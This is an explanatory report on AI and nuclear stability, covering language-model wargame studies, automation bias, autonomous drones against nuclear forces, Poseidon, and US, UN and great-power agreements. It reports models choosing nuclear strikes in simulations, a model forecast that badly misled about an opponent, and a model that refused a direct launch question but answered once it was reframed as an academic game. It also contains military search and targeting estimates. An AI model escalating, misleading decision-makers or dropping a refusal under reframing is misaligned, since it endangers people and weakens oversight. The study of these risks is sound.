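Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) began this line of research with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. According to skyresearch, they tested five models in three scenarios, each with eight simulated nations. The models included earlier versions of ChatGPT and Claude, as well as Meta's Llama-2 Chat, Axios reports in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

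Payne replaced the eight nations with two leaders and added explicit forecasts, public signals that a player could go back on, a memory of past deception, and deadlines. These additions reveal more about how a model handles a rival. But comparing the two studies cannot show whether newer models are more or less aggressive than older ones, because both the game and the models changed.

Among later studies, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) focuses on controlling escalation rather than measuring it, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds scenarios about proliferation and arms control.

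*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (August 2026) tests nine models on a single decision. Each model plays the only nuclear-armed country in a dispute over a fictional resource. The first nine rounds are scripted, with tension rising, and the model chooses only the tenth move, from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (nuclear launch). A launch destroys the opponent and wins the game with no possibility of retaliation. The experiment varies the language of the prompt.

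This design removes deterrence, so it can't show how a model would behave against an enemy that could strike back. It does isolate a model's willingness to launch when the rules impose no penalty for launching. During preparation, several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part once the same choice appeared as a move in an academic game. A refusal in a chat window is therefore weak evidence about what the same model would recommend inside a planning tool.

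### People who take advice from machines

Human control protects against a bad recommendation only if the human can recognise one. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how people's knowledge of AI affects their trust in it. They gave an identification task to representative samples totalling 9,000 adults in nine countries, and varied whether advice came from a person or an AI system and how competent they said the adviser was.

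The people with the least experience of AI distrusted it slightly too much. Those who knew a little more tended towards automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. If the pattern holds in a warning centre, a short introductory course on AI could make an officer more likely to trust it too much.

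The survey's finding may not hold for officers facing a nuclear warning. The participants were members of the public, and a survey can't reproduce the training, the colleagues or the fear of a real alert. Earlier research on algorithm aversion, which Horowitz and Kahn cite, found that people grow more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise. This suggests that such officers might trust software too little.

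Professional training doesn't remove the problem, though. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents involving Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences, and concludes that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into "crucial and even obvious errors". Air defence is the closest case to missile warning, because its operators must also identify something in flight within minutes. But case studies of accidents don't show how often operators correctly overruled the machine.

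Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* links the same bias to misjudgements and inadvertent escalation. Even with a human in the loop, the size of the effect depends on how often that person really checks. Suppose software produces 100 false warnings, and an officer recognises 90% of the false warnings they examine properly. An officer who examines all 100 will accept 10 as real, while one who examines only 20 and trusts the software on the rest will accept 82.

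A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) describes automation bias and algorithm aversion as opposite dangers. In early warning, an officer who trusts the software too much (automation bias) may pass on a false alarm, while one who trusts it too little (algorithm aversion) may ignore its correct judgement that a flash is only sunlight. Telling officers to be sceptical of AI would therefore not be enough, because they need to know when to believe it.

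### RAND's games of 2020

Before language models were used as players in wargames, RAND, an American research organisation, used wargames to study forces with autonomous weapons. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, recommended that planners evaluate the risk of escalation from new systems and new ways of operating them, and called for more games at the operational and strategic levels. A Sasakawa Peace Foundation article that discusses RAND's wargame says deterrence might change because people would have to deter machines, machines would have to deter people, and machines would have to deter each other.

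In a separate RAND study of much smaller battles, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles in company-level fights between American and Russian forces. The researchers wrote the rules and statistics for the vehicles' performance, so the results partly reflect their assumptions about the technology. Such games are more useful for learning how players might use a new weapon than for predicting how well it would work.

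### From the game to real command

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and no state has acknowledged doing so. His 95% figure therefore isn't an estimate of the chance that AI will start a nuclear war. It gives some reason to keep the existing promises that humans will make these decisions, but those promises already had strong support.

The games also can't show that language models are more aggressive than people. ChinaTalk describes models in simulations as "more trigger-happy than humans", but no humans played Payne's game. A fairer comparison would put people and models in the same scenarios. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, did this with 214 national security experts, according to skyresearch. Even that would not settle how real leaders behave. Panda and Reddie remark that wargame data, too,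 seem to overstate willingness to use nuclear weapons, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

The results are more relevant to AI that advises people. Payne notes that armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, and predicting an opponent's next move is an obvious task for it. In his games, between 6% and 11% of each model's forecasts fell at least 200 points below what the opponent then did. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's repeated failure to carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into an all-out attack. A leader who relied on Gemini's forecast would have been badly misled, even with full authority over the launch decision.

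The Biden–Xi pledge would not prevent this, because it covers only the decision itself. A stronger rule would also cover the software that informs the decision, including how developers test it. Because the models' behaviour changed so much between scenarios, a calm result in one test is weak evidence of how a model would behave in an urgent crisis. Testers would have to vary the deadline, the wording and probably the language. Automation bias also matters for this rule, because it affects how many of the software's errors the person will catch.

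A model's advice could also encourage restraint. In one game of the scenario that warned of an imminent enemy strike, Claude wrote that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could cause the war Claude was trying to prevent. It opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, which resembles Petrov's caution in 1983. In another game with the same scenario, however, Gemini chose an all-out attack by the fourth turn.

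The LessWrong post suggests letting AI veto a nuclear escalation but never begin one. This would be compatible with a rule that only a human may order a launch. But nuclear powers would be hard to persuade, because they would have to accept that a software fault or enemy tampering could block their retaliation.

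## How could autonomous weapons upset the nuclear balance?

A rival's autonomous drones could threaten a country's nuclear forces even if that country kept AI out of its nuclear command. They could track the submarines and mobile missiles it relies on for retaliation, or attack its radars and command posts. If both sides used autonomous forces, a small clash could become a battle before anyone intervened. A drone could also carry a nuclear weapon. Remotely controlled weapons can already do some of this, so it matters how much autonomy adds to the danger.

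### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

To threaten a missile submarine, an attacker has to detect it, tell it apart from ships, whales and wrecks, follow it, and pass its position to something that can sink it. To disarm the owner, the attacker has to do this to every missile submarine the owner has at sea at about the same time.

Uncrewed vessels help mainly with detecting and following submarines. A navy can afford more of them than crewed ships and leave them at sea for longer. Machine learning could help recognize submarines and may pick out fainter sounds. In 2016 the US military research agency DARPA launched Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship designed to trail quiet diesel submarines for long periods. These have much less endurance than the nuclear-powered submarines that carry most of the world's submarine-based nuclear missiles.

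Search theory gives a rough idea of how many vessels a navy would need. If N vessels search an area A at random for a time t, each moving at speed v and detecting anything within a strip of width W, the chance of finding a given submarine is:

P = 1 − e^(−NWvt/A)

Suppose the submarine is somewhere in 5 million square kilometres of ocean, about twice the area of the Mediterranean. Each vessel moves at 20 km/h and can detect a submarine up to 5 km away on either side, so W is 10 km. A hundred vessels would have about a 9% chance of finding the submarine in a day. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,100 vessels. Even then, if four submarines were at sea, the navy would have nearly a one in five chance of missing at least one, and one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

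Doubling the detection range would halve the number of vessels needed, but countermeasures would increase it. If the submarine became quiet enough to halve the range, the navy would need 6,200 vessels. The calculation also leaves out false contacts, which would occupy many of the searchers.

A sensible navy would greatly shrink the search area, though, by waiting outside the submarine's port or in a strait and following it from there. The submarine's owner could respond with escorts and decoys, or by blocking the uncrewed vessel trailing it. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so an underwater drone that finds a submarine must surface or send a sound signal to report it. The sea will probably remain a good hiding place for some time, but less so for a country whose submarines are noisy or have to pass through narrow waters.

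Mobile missile launchers are easier to see than submarines, and they hide by moving. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 km/h and an attacker's missile takes half an hour to arrive. The launcher could then be anywhere within 20 km of where the attacker last saw it, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If a nuclear warhead destroys launchers within 5 km, the attacker would need at least 16 warheads to cover that area. If a drone overhead reported the launcher's position one minute before impact, the launcher could move less than a kilometre before the warhead arrived, and one warhead would be enough if the warhead could change course. An armed drone could attack the launcher directly.

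These assumptions favour the defender in one respect, because real launchers mostly keep to roads. But drones would have to survive over a nuclear power's territory, and launchers can hide in tunnels or among decoys. The attacker again has to find nearly all the launchers.

Autonomous weapons could weaken nuclear stability even before they are able to find a rival's nuclear forces. A government that merely suspects its rival can find its forces may disperse them early in a crisis, build more of them or adopt launch on warning. China has more reason to worry than Russia or the United States because its arsenal is much smaller.

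### Striking radars and bombers

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked a Russian early-warning radar station at Armavir, in the south-west, and a few days later another near Orsk, well over 1,000 km from Ukrainian-held territory. Satellite images showed damage at Armavir, but damage at Orsk was harder to confirm. Ukrainian officials argued that Russia used such radars to watch Ukrainian military activity. US officials worried that Moscow would see the attacks as an attempt to weaken its nuclear deterrent.

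These attacks required little or no AI. A radar station is a large building at a known location, so people can choose it as the target and program its coordinates into a drone, much as they have done with cruise missiles for decades. No public evidence shows that software selected either target.

Losing a radar removes the independent check on satellite warnings. In the earlier crisis example, a second sensor that showed nothing cut the estimated chance of a real attack from 91% to 9%. A leader with a broken radar cannot get that reassurance. The attack on the radar might also look like the start of a nuclear strike, which would make the leader more likely to believe the satellite warning.

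Both the 2020 version of Russia's published nuclear policy and its November 2024 replacement allow for nuclear use in response to attacks on critical sites if their loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. Russia did not respond that way to Ukraine's drone attacks in 2024, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to read the attacks as the prelude to a Ukrainian nuclear strike. The same damage would be much more frightening during a confrontation with the United States.

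On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with small drones. Its security service, the SBU, smuggled the drones into Russia in trucks and launched them near several air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Kyiv claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. US officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 and destroyed about half of those.

The attack relied mostly on smuggling and remote control. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators, who controlled them through Russian mobile-phone networks. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and then used AI to continue along a planned route towards a designated target. It did not say how many did so, and people had already chosen the targets.

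More autonomy would have removed two limits on the operation. Russia could have stopped piloted drones by shutting down or jamming the mobile networks, and Ukraine needed roughly one operator for each drone. If the drones could recognise parked bombers by themselves, a few people could launch thousands, and jamming would do much less to stop them.

The loss did not come close to disarming Russia. Kristensen and Korda estimate that bombers account for only about 11% of its deployed warheads. Small drones also can't destroy missiles in hardened silos or submerged submarines, but they could hit submarines in port, mobile launchers in the open, radar antennas and communications masts. Defenders can use nets, shelters, guns and jammers against drones, and aircraft shelters, at least, are an old technology.

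### Clashes that outrun commanders

Suppose two navies send armed, uncrewed boats to the same strait. One navy has programmed its boats to fire at any vessel that comes within 500 metres at high speed. The other has programmed its boats to approach and block any vessel that aims a targeting radar at them. A boat from the first navy aims its targeting radar at a boat from the second to identify it. The second boat speeds in to block the first, which opens fire, and the second navy's boats fire back. All of this could take less than a minute. Both rules were defensive, and neither side's programmers knew about the other side's rule.

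Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to push US share prices down by about 9% and most of the way back within the hour. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but opposing navies have no shared authority that can stop them both.

No two autonomous forces are publicly known to have escalated a fight in this way. In RAND's 2020 wargame on deterrence, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but that was one game with rules written by its designers. Getting from a lost boat to a nuclear war would also take a long series of decisions, most of them by people, unless the automated response reached something more valuable, such as a radar or a missile submarine's escort. The more realistic worry is that leaders would learn of the clash only after a dozen exchanges, and would see their own side's losses without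 a clear account of who started it.

American military planning is moving towards faster systems. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the passage in the doctrine is about future systems and the Pentagon was describing current practice.

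Uncrewed systems can also help keep an incident from escalating, because no crew die when one is lost. When Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved strikes and then called them off. He said killing an estimated 150 people would not have been proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. China seized a US Navy underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016 and returned it within days. A Russian fighter collided with a US drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, and the United States protested but did not retaliate with force.

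This advantage may be large, but governments also take more risks with uncrewed craft. Iran might have hesitated to shoot at a plane with a pilot, and the United States might have hesitated to send one so close. Autonomous systems could therefore produce more incidents, each less dangerous. The three cases each involved a single machine and gave leaders hours or days to think. Leaders would not have that time in an exchange of fire between two automated fleets. Rules for encounters at sea also assume that each ship has a crew member on the bridge.

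### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that Putin announced in 2018, is the clearest example of an uncrewed vehicle built to deliver a nuclear weapon. Phoenix Television's website ifeng (2026), relaying the Russian newspaper Izvestia, describes it as about 20 metres long, up to 2 metres wide and believed to travel at 60 to 70 knots. El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* gives a claimed range of 10,000 km and a speed of up to 100 knots. Outsiders have not confirmed any of these figures.

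Two submarines are meant to carry Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo. The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* reports that the Belgorod has four launch tubes and that the Khabarovsk, which began sea trials in August 2026, reportedly has six. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), Putin said in July that Russia was moving towards putting Poseidon on combat duty. Experts consulted by Izvestia expect this to happen before 2030. The Insider finds no confirmation that a finished, deployable weapon exists, and notes that modelling contradicts the claim, popular on Russian television, that Poseidon could cause a radioactive tsunami.

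Poseidon may need less AI than its reputation suggests. Western naval analysts consider it closer to a giant torpedo than to a drone, according to El Español's *Así avanza el submarino Khabarovsk, diseñado para los torpedos nucleares Poseidón* (2026). People choose which harbour it attacks, so it only has to navigate there and avoid obstacles. Russian commentators also claim that it could strike groups of warships. Because warships move, Poseidon would have to find them itself or receive updates on the way, and no public source explains how it would do either.

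Dmitry Boltenkov, one of Izvestia's experts, says that Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean and set off when it receives a signal. If so, people would still order the attack, but the weapon would take about three and a half days to travel 10,000 km at 120 km/h, compared with half an hour for a missile. A war could end in that time, and it is unclear whether Russia could recall the weapon while it was deep underwater.

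The same slowness makes Poseidon a poor weapon for a surprise attack on missiles or command posts. Slovenske novice's *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic* quotes two Western analysts who agree. William Alberque thinks it was designed mainly for retaliation, and Richard Connolly expects that Russia would use it only once a general nuclear war was under way. Russia already has enough missiles to retaliate, so Poseidon changes the present balance little. It would matter more if American missile defences improved greatly, and fear of this led Russia to revive the idea.

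Poseidon's indirect effects may be larger. According to the Slovenian article, it could draw the West into an expensive arms race. Poseidon may be noisy at high speed, so NATO's natural response would be to install more underwater sensors, and these might also detect Russian missile submarines. Russia would then have weakened those submarines, the better of its two underwater deterrents. It is speculative that the same sensors would detect both, since a fast Poseidon and a slow submarine make very different amounts of noise.

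### National rules and programmes

The main American rule is Pentagon directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Some weapons are exempt, including some supervised defences against missile attack, and officials can waive the review in urgent cases.

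The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, calls the supposed requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). An officer could satisfy the directive without approving each target, by judging what an autonomous weapon is likely to attack in an area before sending it there.

The directive's exclusions matter at least as much for nuclear stability. AGORA's copy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, excludes unarmed platforms and mines, so the directive doesn't cover an unarmed, uncrewed vessel that follows a Russian missile submarine and reports its position. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for widening the definition in a different direction, to include the software that links sensors to weapons.

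The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. That deadline passed on 3 September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. The memorandum also rescinded a 2024 memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The new memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and some of the guidance that follows it will be classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban survives in another form.

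Congress may put part of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require the same "appropriate levels of human judgment". If the bill became law, a future administration could not drop the requirement just by rewriting the directive.

Rules also need staff to apply them. The GAO asked officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about the department's responsible AI guidelines. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The division that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, so it can't show how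 common these gaps are.

The Pentagon wants many more uncrewed weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would have a four-star commander and spread drones and robots across the armed forces. The Pentagon had requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them, about three times its earlier spending, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for the command to begin working by 1 October 2027 and for a nominee to lead it by 7 January.

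The command doesn't exist yet, and its legal basis is disputed. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise it. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create it and notify Congress afterwards, but may need legislation for the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support in Congress was shaky.

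The command's approved mission is to produce large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems and make the enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs. The mission doesn't mention nuclear forces, but the Pentagon office preparing the command is also responsible for uncrewed underwater vessels and software that coordinates swarms, according to the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*. Chinese or Russian planners could reasonably ask whether those vessels will search for their nuclear-armed submarines.

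China and Russia publish much less, and neither has issued a detailed public equivalent of the American directive. China showed very large uncrewed submarines and stealthy combat drones at its military parade in September 2025, but a parade reveals little about software or missions. In Geneva, Chinese diplomats have proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined as those that meet several conditions at once, including that nobody could stop them after launch. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would not affect most real programmes.

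Russia established a separate branch for uncrewed forces in 2025. That year, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could use AI to search for and select targets. Ukraine has examined wreckage, which is better evidence than an advertisement, but a capable computer in a drone doesn't show how often the drone attacks without an operator.

### Which weapons matter to nuclear stability?

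Whether a weapon threatens nuclear stability depends mostly on what it can reach, which is a separate question from whether it is autonomous. The table's second column shows whether each weapon meets the earlier definition of an autonomous weapon, and the last column lists possible rules, which no government has yet agreed to.

| Example | Autonomous weapon? | Main concern | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
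| Unarmed vessel that trails missile submarines | No | Nuclear | Minimum distances or areas closed to trackers |
| Drone programmed to hit a particular warning radar | No | Nuclear | Promise not to attack warning and command sites |
| Poseidon aimed at a port | Probably not | Nuclear | Limit on numbers in a nuclear treaty |
| Drone that finds and attacks soldiers by itself | Yes | Humanitarian | Ban or restrictions on targeting people |
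| Autonomous swarm that hunts mobile missiles | Yes | Both | Restrictions on its use near nuclear forces |

A treaty banning autonomous weapons would probably not have covered the attacks on Armavir and Orsk or most of the drones used in June 2025, because people chose the targets. A separate promise not to attack early-warning radars would not protect civilians from drones that misidentify them as soldiers.

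The countries that need to agree are different too. The United States, Russia and China could settle most of the nuclear rules among themselves, although Ukraine's attacks show that a country without nuclear weapons can also damage a nuclear power's warning system. Dozens of countries can build or buy drones that hunt people, so a humanitarian agreement needs many more members. If the two were negotiated together, a dispute over the definition of autonomy could delay a promise about radars that doesn't depend on that definition.

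## What have the great powers agreed so far?

The United States, Russia and China have no treaty on military AI. They have made a few joint statements, voted on United Nations resolutions and given their own accounts of private talks. Joint statements deserve more trust than one government's account of a private agreement, because each government can hold the other to wording they both published. The other government can dispute a one-sided account or decline to confirm it.

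### Promises about nuclear weapons, 2022 to 2024

In January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers, published a joint statement on preventing nuclear war. In it they repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. According to the text from the Russian news agency TASS (2022), each country also said it intended to maintain and strengthen its national measures against unauthorised or unintended nuclear use.

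The statement, issued seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, doesn't mention AI. Its promise to guard against unintended use of nuclear weapons arguably covers warning software that could cause such use by mistaking sunlight for missiles. But each government chooses its own measures and doesn't have to tell the others what they are.

Later that year the United States, Britain and France went further, without Russia and China. In a joint paper for the NPT's members, they promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise covers warning and advice as well as the leader's choice. It closely matches that year's US Nuclear Posture Review.

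It is less clear whether the United States still stands by the promise. In February 2023 the State Department included it in a declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to endorse, but left it out of the revised version that November. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, attributes the promise to France and Britain alone and doesn't explain why it leaves out the United States. In June 2026 Trump rescinded the guidance that had applied the promise to American agencies, though none of this amounts to a public renunciation.

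China accepted a narrower promise in the Biden–Xi statement of 16 November 2024, which covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader signed anything, but both governments included the statement in their accounts of the meeting, and the UN General Assembly has since recorded it as an affirmation by both countries. Russia has not made either promise.

### The vote on AI in nuclear command

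On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

The Assembly "demands" in the first paragraph that humans keep control and oversight of these systems, including any that use AI. In the second, it urges the nuclear powers to publish policies that affirm this principle and put it into practice. Those policies should also affirm that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Assembly also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on its agenda for 2026.

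Resolutions like 80/23 aren't legally binding, even when they contain the word "demands". But 80/23 covers much more than the Biden–Xi statement, because it applies to nuclear command, control and communications, which include early warning. It doesn't define control or oversight, though, so a government could claim to comply just by having an officer watch a screen.

None of the nine nuclear-armed countries voted for the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists votes against from the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

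*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, summarises their reasons. Russia thought the Assembly shouldn't discuss the subject until the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text didn't reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover nuclear risks from AI outside command systems too, and complained that the text didn't account for differences in how the nuclear powers run these systems and how much they disclose.

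The Western objection is partly fair. The resolution's preamble mentions benefits, but mainly for verifying disarmament, and it omits the possibility that better software could reduce false alarms. However, the Assembly did not ask any country to keep AI out of nuclear command, so a country could use AI to improve its radars and still comply. The omission therefore did not change what the resolution required.

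The British and French votes are particularly odd because both countries opposed a demand that resembles their own policy. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to stop even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. If so, the votes are weak evidence of whether these governments intend to keep humans in control, and better evidence that they don't want other countries to define that control.

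American opposition also extends beyond nuclear weapons. In 2024 the United States supported a general resolution on military AI, and the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records only Russia and North Korea as voting against it in committee. A year later the United States voted against a similar resolution, which passed the Assembly by 167 to 5. That resolution called for informal discussions in Geneva, but the American delegation said it risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", Klare reports.

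It is unclear whether the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a follow-up to 80/23 in autumn 2026. There was little progress elsewhere that year. The NPT's review conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), so it produced no agreed final document that could have set out a common position on AI. India, which had abstained on 80/23, told the committee in October that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). Like the Biden–Xi statement, India's covers only the final decision.

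In early December, 75 countries at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons warned about AI in nuclear command and called on the nuclear powers to keep their arsenals under full human control. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that none of the nine nuclear-armed countries attended.

### The US-China talks on AI

The talks that Trump and Xi began in 2026 are about AI in general, and military use is only one possible subject. In September, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes these exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments made the talks more formal.

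The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A White House fact sheet, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The next exchange was due by November.

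According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the Chinese foreign ministry reported that the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. This separate agreement is closer to traditional arms control, but it is weaker than a signed memorandum, and the ministry's one-page statement gave few details.

The incident channel has no public definition of an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing them. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack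 that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says news of any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

Sisson's case would be the hardest to handle. Suppose American warning software mistakes a Chinese space launch for an attack. For the channel to help, US officers would have to realise within minutes that the software was at fault and admit to China that their warning system had failed. They might not know the cause until much later. NORAD's engineers needed more than three days to trace the fault of June 1980. A channel for false alarms would work better if either side could use it without knowing whether AI was involved.

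On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue's purpose. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models "before their release" and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Testing is a promising area for cooperation because engineers on both sides face many of the same problems. But "release" suggests models that companies sell, so the exchange may not cover missile-warning software, which armed forces don't release.

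Trump has also limited what the dialogue can do. After the September summit he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and would rather not share its work with China while it was ahead. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who favours AI in early warning, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. VOA reports that McGuire still saw some value in the talks as a confidence-building measure. It is unclear whether the two sides held a round of talks in November apart from the leaders' meeting.

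### Two meetings in Shenzhen

On 19 November Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Putin then joined them for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. All three governments published the summit's declaration, so its text is easy to check. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, found that the main difference between the versions was the order of the leaders and countries.

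The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Global Times, 2026) has four points. The first three deal with reform of the United Nations, the supply of refined petroleum and the limits of the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and promise to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The declaration doesn't set a date or agenda for this dialogue, name who will take part, or mention AI.

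Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that "optics took precedence over substance" in the think tank's *Six Experts on the Significance of Trump, Xi, and Putin’s First Trilateral* (2026), which is a reasonable description of the text. Still, the three countries had few existing talks to build on. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the United States and China last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. Washington had broken off stability talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine. The new dialogue, if it takes place, will at least include all three countries.

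Most of what is known about China's position on warhead numbers comes from Trump. In May he said that Xi had given "a very positive response" to a cap covering the United States, Russia and China, according to WDEF's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). Before the Shenzhen summit he told Fox News that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing for me". That cut would leave about 1,700 warheads in the American stockpile, still nearly three times as many as China has. China has not confirmed the offer. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the other two countries make deep cuts first, but one omission isn't enough to show that China's policy has changed.

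The day after Trump and Xi met, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview, he described the agreement as a rule that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

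These versions would have very different effects. "Any military decisions" would include a type of ship's gun that both countries already have, which fires automatically at incoming missiles. "Major military operation" would probably exclude both that gun and a single drone that picks out and attacks a tank. "Involved" is also vague, because a general who approves an offensive is involved in it even if drones then choose all the targets.

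Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, gives the Chinese account. It reports Xi telling Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article doesn't claim that Trump agreed, and it doesn't single out military uses. "Control" is a stronger word than "involved", but Xi applied it to AI in general, so he committed China to nothing specific about weapons.

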